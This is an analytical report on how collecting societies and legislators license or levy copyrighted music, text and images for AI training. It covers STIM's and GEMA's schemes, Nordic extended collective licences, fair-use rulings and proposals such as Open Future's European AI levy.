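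Under STIM's *License for AI services*, the buyer may copy and analyse music to train a model. The model's users may then generate songs and, in some cases, release them on streaming services. Large advertising campaigns, films, television and radio need a separate agreement. The licence covers one version of the model, so a company must buy a new one if it retrains the model or trains it further. Nobody can reliably remove a song from a finished model, but creators can at least reconsider their consent when a new version needs a licence.

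The buyer must also label its output as AI-generated and ensure that it does not shrink the pool of royalties for ordinary music. The second condition is hard to meet because streaming services typically divide a pool of money according to plays. Each play of a generated song therefore slightly reduces what other songs earn, and Songfox cannot control what people listen to.

Under STIM's licence, an AI company pays a training fee, which depends on factors such as the number of works and the size of its business, plus a share of its revenue from the service and the generated music. STIM explains these principles publicly but keeps the rates confidential.

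STIM divides the money from training equally among the licensed works. If a company paid €100,000 to train on 5,000 works, each would earn €20, whether it was a hit or had never been on the radio. This avoids estimating each work's influence, but it favours people with long catalogues. A composer with 200 short background pieces would receive €4,000.

Money from outputs is meant to be divided according to how much each work influenced them. The buyer has to hire an approved attribution company, such as Sureel, to estimate which works shaped the generated music, and initially sends STIM the results every month. STIM describes the technology as relatively new and untested. If the estimates prove unreliable, STIM will divide the output money according to how the AI service used the works in training. This is a sensible precaution because attribution scores have done poorly in tests on music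 models.

CISAC's announcement describes Sureel, the attribution company, as a neutral third party. However, the newsletter item *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI*, from AInauten, reports that Warner Music Group has acquired Sureel. If so, a company with its own large catalogue would control software that helps determine whose catalogue earns money, and songwriters would have good reason to demand an independent audit.

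The first version of STIM's licence covers only songwriters and publishers who agreed when STIM asked them individually, starting with recordings from the catalogue of Cora Music. That is far fewer than the 100,000 artists on whose behalf STIM had signed, according to Desmarais (2025) in Euronews. The rightholders included so far own both the songs and the recordings, which most songwriters do not. STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included* warns other members that they will need the consent of every co-author and of whoever owns the recording.

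STIM's legal case for charging for outputs is weaker than its case for charging for training. STIM argues that offering an AI service makes the underlying music available to the public, and that a generated song transforms earlier songs whose influence remains in it. But copyright does not usually protect style. STIM can still charge for outputs by contract, because a customer that wants permission to train has to accept the whole licence, including the charge for outputs. A company that does not need permission to train could refuse to pay for generated songs that do not copy existing ones.

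### GEMA's model and its dataset

GEMA published a licensing model in September 2024, a year before STIM signed its first customer. GEMA's *Two components* explains that the model charges for training and for the value that the generated music creates later. GEMA asked for 30% of a provider's net income, many times the 2.20% of revenue that American radio stations pay BMI. Radio stations also pay other societies and have other costs, such as presenters and news, but the gap still shows how much GEMA thinks a music generator depends on its members' songs.

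JASRAC's *海外の著作権管理団体等の生成AIに関する取り組み*, a list by the Japanese music society of what its foreign counterparts have done about AI, mentions no customer for this model.

In July 2026 GEMA began offering a smaller product, PLAI by GEMA. This is a dataset of recordings and descriptive data for which GEMA has cleared the rights in both the songs and the recordings. GEMA aims it at companies whose tools help musicians with tasks such as analysis and transcription. Buyers get clean, labelled files as well as permission, and might pay for the files even where the law let them train for free.

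### Licences to train on text

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses copying from British books and magazines, announced an AI training licence in April 2025 together with the societies that represent authors and publishers. The Express Tribune's *With a collective licence, UK authors get a slice* (2025) reports that the licence would cover training, fine-tuning and retrieval, and that developers would be able to buy it by the end of the year. In a survey by the authors' society, 81% of writers supported a collective licence if it brought payment and transparency. The societies presented the licence mainly as a service for authors who cannot negotiate with technology companies.

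The article mentions no price or buyer. In May 2026, the CLA's Australian counterpart still listed the licence as under development. British law gives developers some reason to want the licence, but they can avoid that law by training abroad.

The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) in the United States sells its AI Systems Training License to developers whose products will serve outside customers. Publishers choose whether to take part. Because CCC's mandates are non-exclusive, publishers with the most valuable catalogues can also license their works directly to the biggest buyers.

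### Licences for prompts at work

Companies already bought CCC's Annual Copyright License so that staff could share articles, and CCC has added the right to use the works in AI tools inside the company. A drug company could have such a tool summarise journal articles for its researchers, for example, but could not use the licence to build a chatbot for the public.

*Collective licensing for AI* (2026), from Australia's Copyright Agency, describes a similar extension. Since May 2025, the agency's annual licence has allowed staff at businesses in fields such as finance, law and marketing to put licensed news articles into prompts. In May 2026 the agency was preparing to add other works that its members had authorised, including journal articles. It was still consulting members about licences for retrieval and for developing models, so it offered no general training licence.

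These workplace licences are easier to sell because customers already deal with the society and the uses resemble photocopying. They do not address the illustrator's main complaint, because the company that trained the chatbot does not pay for them.

Some users object to paying again. Wyber (2026) criticises arrangements requiring researchers and businesses to get another licence to use AI on material they can already lawfully read. He wrote *Apply AI?* for Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for access to research and culture. Publishers can answer that they set their subscription prices for human readers, and that one employee with a good summarising tool may make several subscriptions unnecessary. The users' objection is strongest where a copyright exception already allows the use.

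### How many developers have signed

In 2025 Poland, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, asked member states about their collecting societies, and 24 replied. The Council's summary of the replies, *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations* (2025), found that societies rarely license works for AI training. The few agreements covered narrow projects, such as creating a posthumous work with the rightholders' consent or helping to write scripts. Some societies also licensed press articles.

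Most societies blamed the developers, reporting that AI companies rely on the text and data mining exception, argue that European copyright does not apply to their training, or deny using the works at all. The societies also said that the companies refuse to disclose their datasets, so a society cannot show a company what it owes. These are complaints from one side of a negotiation, but the companies have made the same legal arguments in court.

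The societies have no agreed way to value a work for training. Some respondents suggested a percentage of the AI company's net revenue, and others a flat rate or a comparison with streaming tariffs. One society proposed calculating what a customer would have paid for ordinary music. It knew of two regional television companies that had replaced commercial music with their own AI-generated sounds, and it could work out their old fees. That method suits a broadcaster that has stopped buying music, but it would be hard to apply to a general chatbot.

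The Danish presidency asked again later that year, and half of the twenty states that responded knew of no licence for generative AI, according to the draft summary, the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025). The others reported talks or agreements, mostly in music and the press, and three mentioned collective music licences that societies had signed or expected to sign. Four states described the deals they knew of as individual, and one described them as collective. One of the four said that societies had published AI tariffs but that it was unclear whether anyone had bought a licence under them.

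The market has grown slowly since then. Denmark approved an extended collective licence for data mining in December 2025 (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). JASRAC's list, which runs to September 2026, includes four lawsuits by music societies against AI companies and one signed licence, STIM's. The list is selective and may omit smaller agreements.

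Rightholders' expectations for AI licences are well above current sales. IFRRO, the international federation of text and image societies, surveyed nearly 2,000 people in 2026. Albanese (2026) reports in *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues* that more than half expected AI licences to improve their economic situation greatly.

### Direct deals

Large rightholders have mostly negotiated directly with AI developers. The British Film Institute counted 79 licensing deals for AI training worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, before STIM had signed its first.

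In music, several deals ended lawsuits. Universal Music sued Udio, a song generator, for training on its recordings, and settled in October 2025. The two companies agreed to build a service on which subscribers remix existing recordings and share the results with each other. Artists must give permission for their recordings to appear and can limit how subscribers use them, for example by refusing imitations of their voice. They receive money for training and again when people use their music. Warner Music settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. Universal, Sony and Warner have also licensed Klay, a start-up that trains only on licensed recordings.

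A developer gains more from one of these deals than from a licence with a songwriters' society, because a single agreement covers millions of recordings and ends a lawsuit. A society like STIM generally cannot license recordings. The law firm CMS suggests that such deals could bring separate permissions and prices for uses such as copying a voice, and could let rightholders opt in and later revoke their permission.

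It is less clear what the artists gain. Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* questions how much of the revenue will reach them, and points out that several contributors to one recording may disagree about its use. Respondents to the Council's first questionnaire reported that some producers claim the right to license whole catalogues, including the performers' rights, without asking the performers again. In June 2026, artists' and musicians' organisations from across the Nordic countries jointly demanded collective agreements instead. Sanganee (2026), in *Nordisk kunstnerfront*, reports their complaint that record companies and technology firms were making AI deals in private.

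### Why a developer would pay

In the United States, whether a developer needs a licence depends on fair use, which is at issue in most of the more than 100 copyright cases against AI companies, according to *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026).

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal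 in many circumstances.

Both judges also rejected the authors' argument that Meta and Anthropic had harmed them by not paying for training licences. Chhabria considered this argument circular, because an author loses a fee only if the developer needed permission. The U.S. Copyright Office disagrees and thinks an available licensing market should count against fair use. If the judges are right, American collecting societies cannot strengthen their legal position just by offering a licence.

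Later rulings have not settled whether AI training is fair use. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) compares *Bartz* with *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which had the opposite result. Ross had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), a federal appeal court held on 29 September 2026 that this was not fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI.

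A simple calculation shows how such rulings affect the price. A developer that wants to avoid a lawsuit should be willing to pay up to:

V = p × D + C

Here p is the chance of losing, D is the damages and C is the legal cost. With a 20% chance of losing $50 million and legal costs of $3 million, a licence that removed the whole risk would be worth $13 million. If a favourable ruling reduced the chance to 5%, the value would fall to $5.5 million.

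A society's licence removes only part of a developer's risk, because it covers only the society's own repertoire. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of losing in court and owing $50 million in damages, spread evenly across the works in its dataset. A licence covering a tenth of those works would save it an expected $1 million in damages, but very little in legal costs, since other rightsholders could still sue. This helps to explain why STIM's first customer was a start-up. Unlike a company that has already copied most of the web, a small company can remove nearly all of its risk by training only on licensed music, and it can advertise that it does.

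In Europe, developers need a licence when rights holders have opted out. If the Court of Justice follows Advocate General Szpunar, a collecting society will have to reserve the rights in its members' works before it can sell training licences. The Munich rulings on memorised songs give developers another reason to pay for a licence.

### Do old mandates cover AI?

Few songwriters who joined a society before 2022 were thinking about AI training. The society can argue that they gave it the right to copy their songs, and that training involves copying. The writers can reply that the EU's 2014 directive requires specific consent, and that agreeing to CDs and downloads is weak evidence that they agreed to train a machine that writes competing songs.

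Responses to the first Council questionnaire showed that some large societies had reserved rights in their members' works and told AI companies so, while smaller ones said they had no mandate for AI. One country's intellectual property office considered AI licensing a matter strictly for rightholders and developers. Music societies also face a practical obstacle, because developers collect recordings from all over the internet and a society cannot attach a reservation to a recording it does not control.

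At their 2026 general meeting, STIM's members voted for a separate category of AI rights, which took effect on 1 June. STIM now represents every member's AI rights unless the member withdraws them, but it can license a song for AI use only after the creator has approved that song (STIM, 2026). If a member does nothing, her songs stay out of AI licences, but STIM still monitors her rights.

Under this arrangement, a collecting society protects the rights of creators who do nothing, but does not treat their silence as consent to AI training. The repertoire it can license for training is therefore much smaller. A developer that wants millions of songs will have to wait while members approve them one at a time, and may decide to deal with the record labels instead.

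Even a society with a clear mandate may try to sell licences for uses that need no permission. In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026), an adviser at Finland's finance ministry, asks whether Nordic societies comply with the 2014 directive when their licences include uses that copyright exceptions already allow. She accepts that developers need permission to include protected works in a model's output, but considers it equally obvious that nobody needs permission for a use that an exception clearly covers.

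The Nordic music societies take the opposite position. Their *Position on licensing of generative AI* states that developing and commercialising any AI model requires agreements with rightholders, although it mentions data mining only "if and to the extent it applies". The disagreement matters most to customers who cannot judge the law themselves. Suppose a consultancy subscribes to a trade journal that has not reserved its rights, and uses software to find patterns in the articles. If the price of an AI licence includes that analysis, the consultancy is paying for something the law may already allow.

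The directive requires societies to negotiate in good faith and to set tariffs that are reasonable in relation to the value of the rights. A society could address Still's concern by pricing output and reserved works separately, and by telling customers which uses need no licence. That would probably lower its income from cautious companies, but it would make the licence easier to defend in court.

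### The song and the recording

An AI music developer usually needs rights in both the song and the recording, so the owners of each have to divide the money. On streaming services, the owners of recordings generally receive several times as much as songwriters and music publishers. Independent publishers want to prevent the same split in AI licences.

On 30 September 2026, two of their organisations, IMPEL and IMPF, published seven principles for licensing generative AI. In *IMPEL und IMPF machen sich für Gleichberechtigung bei KI-Vergütung stark*, Schlinger (2026) quotes the second, under which the song should be valued at least as highly as the recording in both training and exploitation. The organisations call this non-negotiable, but it applies only where no other material factors are present, so much remains open to negotiation. Other principles cover works that developers have already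 used in their models or training data. The Australian music society APRA AMCOS supports the framework.

The publishers have a reasonable case for equal shares as a starting point. A model trained on a recording learns its melody and harmony along with its sound, and nobody can yet measure the two contributions separately. Labels can answer that developers need their audio files, and that a service for remixing recordings depends more on the recording than a service that writes new tunes does. Labels also have an advantage because they signed first. If their deals become the market benchmark, most of the money may already be committed before the songwriters' society begins to negotiate.

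## Can a collective licence cover creators who never joined?

STIM licenses a song for AI only after its creator agrees, which keeps the repertoire small. An extended collective licence avoids this limit. A society negotiates terms for its members, and a statute applies those terms to non-members who hold rights in the same kind of work, unless they refuse. The Nordic countries have licensed broadcasting and photocopying this way for decades, and Denmark has now approved the method for AI tools.

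### Nordic radio and school photocopiers

Before 1960, Nordic public broadcasters had agreements with music societies that did not represent every composer. *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) reports that the broadcasters stopped checking who belonged to a society, and the societies promised to cover any claims from non-members. This was convenient but illegal, and the broadcasters risked criminal penalties.

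The broadcasters asked for a compulsory licence, but the rightholders' organisations and the committee drafting the law thought it would take too much from composers. In the early 1960s, the Nordic countries instead extended the existing agreements. A broadcaster with a licence from a representative society could also play similar works by creators who had not joined, and those creators could claim payment or forbid the use.

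Photocopying in schools, which the Nordic countries added in the 1980s, was harder to license because nobody could record exactly which pages teachers copied. Schools often paid a lump sum, and the societies decided internally how to share it. Legislators therefore required societies to give outsiders the same payments and other benefits as members. An outsider who could prove how much a school had copied could also claim individual payment. Unlike broadcasters, schools did not have to avoid a work when they had special reason to think its author would object. AI training resembles photocopying more than radio because its uses are also hard to count.

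### How a Norwegian licence works

On 19 December 2025 the Norwegian society Kopinor licensed the country's National Library to train language models on newspapers. Kopinor signed for the members of 23 organisations of writers, journalists, artists, composers and publishers. The library pays 45 million kroner a year, roughly €4 million, and the price rises with inflation. Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026) contains the full terms.

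The licence covers newspaper text that is at least a year old. It excludes photographs, magazines and the trade press, and the library may not train specialised models that deliver news services. These terms let newspapers sell their archives for training without helping to build a direct competitor, which they could not arrange under a simple copyright exception.

For now, the licence covers only rightholders whom Kopinor represents. It will extend to outsiders if Patentstyret, the Norwegian industrial property office, approves Kopinor as representative for this use. If the law turns out not to cover the use, the parties split the cost of outsiders' claims equally. Otherwise Kopinor pays these claims, much as the music societies once promised to do for broadcasters.

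Equal treatment gives an outsider a claim to money, but she may have to come forward to get it. When Kopinor can identify a rightholder, it pays her directly. Otherwise, it passes the money to rightholders' organisations and keeps some back for later claims, according to its *Årsmelding 2025* (2026). If it can't find someone or get her payment details within three years, it redistributes her money through the organisations.

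Rightholders can remove their works before the agreement starts or at any time afterwards. They can also list individual articles for removal, and the library must delete these from its training collection when the list is updated every three months. But a late removal affects only future training. Models the library has already trained and shared stay in use even if the agreement ends.

If a large group uses its right to leave, the whole agreement could end. The library can renegotiate or cancel if too few texts remain, or if they no longer represent a suitable range of language, genres and periods. One journalist leaving will hardly matter.

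Norwegian authors have also limited what publishers can license on their own. Forleggerforeningen's *Addendum om kunstig intelligens til normalkontraktene for skjønnlitteratur* (2024), an addition to the standard fiction contracts, bars publishers from letting anyone train AI on a novel. The parties intended this protection to last until they agreed on a collective scheme. Kopinor had settled terms for books with the National Library by the time of its annual report.

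### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the CDSM Directive allows but does not require EU member states to offer extended licences. They must limit these licences to well-defined uses for which asking each rightholder would be so burdensome that a licence would be unlikely. The collecting society must be sufficiently representative of rightholders in the works and rights concerned. Swedish law, according to Axhamn, requires it to represent a majority of the authors whose works are used in the field. Danish law requires it to represent a substantial share of the rightholders.

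The society must treat non-members and members equally, and let non-members exclude their works. It must also publicise the licence and this right to opt out a reasonable time before anyone uses works under the licence. It does not have to inform each rightholder personally. Axhamn thinks information on the society's website should generally be enough.

### Denmark's approval of 8 December 2025

The Danish society Tekst & Node licenses the copying of texts and sheet music. In October 2025 it submitted two AI supplements to its existing licences to the culture ministry, which approved them on 8 December. According to Kulturministeriet's *Godkendelse af Tekst & Node i henhold til ophavsretsloven § 50* (2025), one supplement covers copying works into AI tools for teaching in primary and lower secondary schools, or for internal administration in educational institutions. The other lets companies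 and other institutions use works internally in their AI tools.

A teacher could therefore paste a chapter into a chatbot and ask for quiz questions, and an engineering firm could have its own system search Danish handbooks. Neither supplement lets a developer train a chatbot for the public.

The limit to internal use comes from the agreements that Tekst & Node submitted. Schools and employers already paid the society for copying, so it had customers, tariffs and a way to distribute the money. A narrow licence also makes Article 12 easier to satisfy, because the society only has to show that it represents rightholders for that use. A licence to train public models would cover many more kinds of work and might compete with deals large publishers want to make themselves.

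The supplements cover only works whose rightholders live in Denmark. Tekst & Node asked for permission to include foreign works once it has agreements with sister societies abroad. The approval runs until 8 December 2029 and doesn't cover the society's other licences. In July 2026 Kulturministeriet (2026) approved an agreement for lex.dk, a Danish online reference platform. That agreement excludes copying, storing or sharing the works in connection with generative AI.

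### One author and two refusals

Suppose a historian in Aarhus has written a handbook on Danish castles. She owns all the rights and has never joined Tekst & Node. A museum has bought the e-book and holds the society's workplace licence.

Denmark's version of the text and data mining exception allows the museum to mine the handbook without payment unless the historian has reserved her rights. Many Danish rightholders have done so. Foged reports that the music society Koda and the publishers' association advised their members to opt out, and that the broadcaster DR and the newspaper group JP/Politikens Hus have reserved their rights.

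If the historian reserves her rights, the museum needs permission to use her book, but the extended licence can provide it. To prevent that use altogether, she must also forbid Tekst & Node to license the book. Foged calls this a double opt-out.

| What the historian does | May the museum mine the handbook? | Is there money for her? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, under the exception | No |
| Forbids only the collective licence | Yes, under the exception | No |
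| Only reserves her rights | Yes, under the extended licence | Yes, a share of the fees |
| Reserves her rights and forbids the licence | Only if she agrees | Whatever she negotiates |

To be paid for mining, the historian has to object to the exception that allows free mining, but not to the collective licence. An author who hears only about the licence and opts out of it gives up the payment, and her work can still be mined for free. Foged adds that the Danish licence probably also covers uses that the exception does not fully reach, so the historian may still receive some payment even if she does not object to the exception.

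By contrast, if the historian has reserved her rights, the developer of a public chatbot has to ask her for permission, because Tekst & Node's supplements do not cover its use of her work.

### Spain withdraws its decree

Spain was the first EU country to propose an extended licence designed for generative AI. Its government published a draft royal decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after strong opposition from authors' organisations. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, condensed from a 2026 article in the *European Intellectual Property Review*, criticises the draft for requiring developers to stop using a work within ten working days of an opt-out without explaining how they could do this with a model already on the market.

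The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Danish Presidency* (2025) reports that the government promised to bring the opposing parties together. The Society, a federation of societies for screenwriters and directors, would accept an extended licence or several other models, as long as authors get paid. Collecting societies that answered the EU Council's questionnaire also preferred extended licensing. Their support does not prove that authors want it, because a society gains repertoire and income from an extension even when the authors it covers would rather have refused.

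### Australia considers a paid framework

Australia has no text and data mining exception, and the government ruled one out in October 2025. The Attorney-General's Department said it would instead examine a paid collective licensing framework for AI. Its consultation paper set out three options: keeping voluntary licences, creating a statutory licence that nobody could refuse, or introducing extended collective licensing.

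Screenrights' *Submission responding to the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) supports the third option. Screenrights, an Australian society for film and television, argues that voluntary collective licences for films often fail because rightholders don't reply, even when they have no objection. Following up repeatedly can cost more than the licence is worth. Screenrights opposes a statutory licence because some members object morally to working with AI developers, and because Indigenous communities need to be able to protect traditional material.

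In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that no company should train AI on Australian works "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). Rightholders later feared that he was changing course. In a letter of 19 October, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations cited reports that ministers might protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. They also objected to extended licensing because it would let companies take works without permission by default.

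That objection is stronger in Australia than in Europe. If a Danish author has not opted out of mining, developers can already mine her work for free, so she loses nothing if an extended licence brings her payment. An Australian author who did not opt out of the licence would lose the protection of the ordinary rule that a developer must ask first. However, Australians would need to opt out only once, because their law has no mining exception.

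The government had not published a bill by 2 November 2026, when the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote to Albanese about the same proposals. On 24 November, a parliamentary inquiry supported finding a new way to compensate artists. According to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026), the governing Labor party had won the opposition's support for changing copyright law, but the music industry still opposed any change. The inquiry's support makes reform more likely, but it does not settle whether artists could refuse.

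### Can silence count as consent?

The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in *Soulier and Doke* (C-301/15), a 2016 case about a French law on out-of-print books. France's national library listed such books in a public database. If neither the author nor the publisher objected within six months, a collecting society could license digital editions. Two writers, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the scheme.

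The Court accepted that an author can consent implicitly, but only if she has actually been told that somebody else will use her work and how she can stop it. The French law did not ensure that each author received this information. Some authors might not have known about the scheme, so the Court refused to treat their silence as agreement. It also held that an author must be able to end the use without her publisher's cooperation and without having to prove that nobody else owns the digital rights.

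The judgment worried the Nordic countries. They had relied on a recital in an earlier directive that described extended licences as a way of managing rights, which suggested that the licences were not exceptions to copyright. Sweden and other member states then proposed Article 12 to give such licences a firmer legal basis.

Defenders of extended licensing can answer the legal objection fairly well. When the Court ruled, EU law had no provision authorising the French scheme, but Article 12 has since authorised licences that meet its conditions. The safeguards also leave a creator who never joined better off than an ordinary exception would. A society that represents her peers negotiates the price, she has the same claim to the money as members, and she can opt out.

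Article 12 does less to answer the moral objection. The Court wanted authors to receive the information, whereas Article 12 requires only reasonable publicity. A notice on Tekst & Node's website may reach a Danish textbook writer who follows her profession's news, but it is very unlikely to reach a hobby photographer abroad. An outsider who never saw the notice has not agreed to anything in the ordinary sense. The law presumes she would accept terms her peers negotiated.

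The presumption that creators consent unless they opt out is reasonable for school copying, which most textbook authors know about and many are already paid for. It is much weaker for a new use such as AI training, which could compete with an author's own work. Opting out also achieves less than it does in radio, because a station can stop playing a song, while a work is hard to remove from a model already trained on it.

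### The Google Books settlement

An American court considered a similar proposal after Google scanned millions of library books without asking their authors. Authors and publishers sued, and in 2008 the parties agreed on a $125 million settlement. The deal would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books, including those by authors who had never heard of the lawsuit, unless the copyright owners opted out. A new registry would have collected the owners' share of the revenue.

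Judge Denny Chin rejected an amended version of the Google Books settlement in March 2011. He thought it would reward Google for copying without permission and give the company an advantage over competitors that had not done so. He also thought Congress, not private parties, should decide what happens to books whose owners nobody can find. He suggested that an opt-in settlement would remove many of the objections.

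An extended licence avoids some of these problems because legislators create the scheme, a public authority approves the society, and other companies can apply for the same kind of licence. But owners who want to refuse must still come forward, which was one of Chin's concerns. Rejecting such schemes also carries a risk. Google won the case in 2013 because the court found that scanning books for a search tool was fair use, and an appeal court agreed in 2015. Authors who had stayed silent throughout received no fee for that use and could not refuse it.

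### What creators tell surveys

Screenrights surveyed its members, who include producers, writers, directors and distributors. Of those who responded, 64.2% were willing to license their work to AI developers or not opposed to doing so. Within that group, 82.3% said they could not arrange a licence themselves or were unsure whether they could, which works out to about 53% of all respondents.

The Screenrights survey is useful evidence that individual deals do not suit many smaller rightholders. It is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for collective licensing, because Screenrights counts willing members together with those who merely did not object. More than a third of respondents were in neither group. Screenrights also used the survey to argue for a scheme it might administer, and its members have already chosen to join a society.

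Other surveys give different impressions partly because their questions differed. Nearly all the artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed wanted to be able to block AI crawlers, while most writers in the British authors' society survey supported a collective licence with payment and transparency. The same person could give both answers, since she may want the power to refuse and still accept a good offer. Someone who supports a collective licence may also object to a society licensing her work before she has joined. None of these surveys shows whether creators would accept payment without credit.

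Some performers want collective bargaining because they distrust individual contracts. The Danish Artists' Union and the Danish Musicians' Union have reserved their members' generative AI rights with all record companies operating in Denmark. They intend to negotiate those rights themselves and have told members to refer any contract with an AI clause to their union. But the unions act for their members, so their campaign is not evidence that non-members want the same representation.

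### Would it work across Europe?

Axhamn believes that extended licensing could strike a fair balance once many rightholders have opted out of the mining exception. Developers would then need permission from more people than they could ask individually. A collecting society could grant that permission at a negotiated price, and authors would keep the right to withdraw from the licence. He warns that the Nordic model depends on well-run societies that authors and users trust. A country could pass the same law but lack a society able to negotiate licences or distribute the money.

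The *European Intellectual Property Review* article also describes extended licensing as potentially the most balanced compromise, but questions whether national schemes can give developers enough certainty. A licence under Article 12 has effect only in the country that grants it. A developer that made all its training copies in Denmark might need only a Danish licence for those copies. But if the model had memorised protected texts, offering it in Germany could still infringe copyright there, as GEMA's case against OpenAI suggests.

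A broader licence could cover memorised passages that appear in outputs, but it would take more control from authors who had never agreed to it. Developers might also have to pay twice for works they had licensed directly. A society could reduce its fee to account for those works, though it would need to know which works were in the developer's dataset and which of them were covered by private deals.

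The article argues instead for building digital systems for voluntary licensing. It compares these with online advertising exchanges, which handle billions of tiny transactions a day, and suggests that the planned EU opt-out registry could grow into a licensing hub. Developers could then buy rights across borders without new copyright legislation. But if the historian in Aarhus had never registered her handbook, a developer would still have no simple way to license it.

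## Should creators be paid even where they cannot refuse?

Every licence, including an extended one, requires a society and a developer to agree on terms, whereas a statutory remuneration right needs no agreement because the law specifies who must pay. Under such a right, creators usually cannot forbid the use, but some proposals for AI would add payment to the EU opt-out while keeping creators' right to refuse.

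### The levy on tape recorders

The main precedent is the levy on private copying. In 1955 the collecting society GEMA won a ruling that West Germans needed permission to record protected music at home, but it could not check what people recorded there. It then wanted sellers of tape recorders to collect their customers' identity details. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this in 1964, partly to protect privacy in the home. A year later the legislature allowed private recording and required manufacturers of recording machines to pay a levy instead.

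Since 2001 an EU directive has let member states permit private copying if rightholders receive fair compensation. Many countries collect it through a levy on phones, memory cards or blank discs. The manufacturer or importer pays the levy to a collecting society and usually adds the cost to the price. A songwriter receives a share of the levy even though she cannot stop people from copying her record for personal use.

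The EU's Court of Justice has tied these levies to the harm that copying causes. In *Padawan* (2010) it held that Spain could not charge the levy on equipment that businesses bought for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying. In *ACI Adam* (2014) it refused to let the Dutch scheme cover copies from pirated sources. By the same logic, a company that trained on Books3 could not assume that paying a levy excused its use of pirated books.

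The levy solved two problems: GEMA could not monitor home recording, and people at home could not negotiate with every songwriter. AI training mainly raises the second problem, because the companies that build large models are few and easy to bill. The case for a levy is therefore good for scattered works like the illustrator's drawings, and weaker for large catalogues that developers already license.

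### Three places to charge

Suppose a company trains an image model in California. A second company, in Berlin, buys access to the model for a greeting-card app, and a customer uses the app to make a picture. A law could require payment from the Californian company for training the model or for selling access to it in the EU, or from the Berlin company for the picture.

A charge for training fits copyright law most closely, because training copies works. But European law generally does not govern copying in California, and the developer could owe the money before the model brings in any revenue. A charge for selling access in the EU avoids both problems. A charge on outputs applies to the service that competes with human card designers, but somebody has to decide which outputs compete.

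At a German authors' conference, Josef Drexl of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition said a fair system would require payment for every use of AI, including uses whose output copies nothing, and would apply the law of the country where the service is sold (Drexl, 2025). He considers the Munich court's approach in GEMA's case against OpenAI insufficient for this because it depends on copies inside the model. He also doubts that offering an AI service already counts as communicating existing works to the public. If he is right, legislators would have to create a new legal claim to payment.

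### Paying for training

Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia proposed a statutory right to payment for commercial AI training in *The Forgotten Creator* (2024). They want the money to reach creators themselves, since the right to refuse often belongs to a publisher or label by the time a developer seeks permission. Geiger, who bases his case for such a right on human rights, would still let authors object on moral grounds in limited cases.

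Nicola Lucchi also recommended statutory remuneration in a July 2025 study for the European Parliament. He argues that the EU's text and data mining exceptions are poorly suited to generative AI. But his study calls for harmonised opt-outs as well, so he does not treat payment as a substitute for consent.

In a December 2025 working paper, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, with no right for owners to refuse. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* explains that payment would depend on the developer's revenue, so a company would owe money once its product earned some. Collecting societies would distribute the money to registered rightholders. The software industry association Nasscom dissented and asked for a text and data mining exception with an opt-out.

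A working paper does not change the law, so if the Delhi High Court's provisional view in ANI's case against OpenAI holds, developers will owe nothing for storing articles during training unless the Indian parliament passes a law requiring payment.

### Paying to sell in Europe

In the *Financial Times* in 2026, the French AI developer Mistral called for a European content levy, which would be a charge on its own industry. A levy could suit Mistral because it would replace an unpredictable legal risk with a known cost, and because smaller developers find it harder than Google or OpenAI to sign deals with one publisher after another.

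Open Future, the European digital policy group, suggested a levy on commercial AI systems in June 2025. Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright* presented it as redistribution beyond copyright, to support everyone who produces, preserves and shares knowledge. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), published on 10 November, sets out the mechanism in more detail and bases it on copyright and market-access law.

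A company that commercially supplied access on the EU market to a model trained on publicly available content would have to pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single European fund. This would apply wherever the company was based and wherever it had trained the model. In return, rightholders could no longer use Article 4 of the CDSM Directive to opt publicly available works out of training.

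Under Open Future's proposal, creators could not waive their claim, and only collecting societies could exercise it. Most of the fund would go through those societies to creators and rightholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Open Future has not decided how large these shares would be, or how to measure access where a company does not sell it separately.

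Rightholders would keep control over content behind paywalls and other access barriers, and could still license it. The plan also does not cover retrieval, so a newspaper could keep negotiating over chatbots that look up its articles. These terms suit a newspaper with subscribers better than the illustrator. She could refuse training only by putting her portfolio behind a login, where the art directors she wants to impress would not see it.

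Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, but takes sole responsibility for the proposal. Both companies would benefit from legal certainty, and their American competitors would pay on the same terms.

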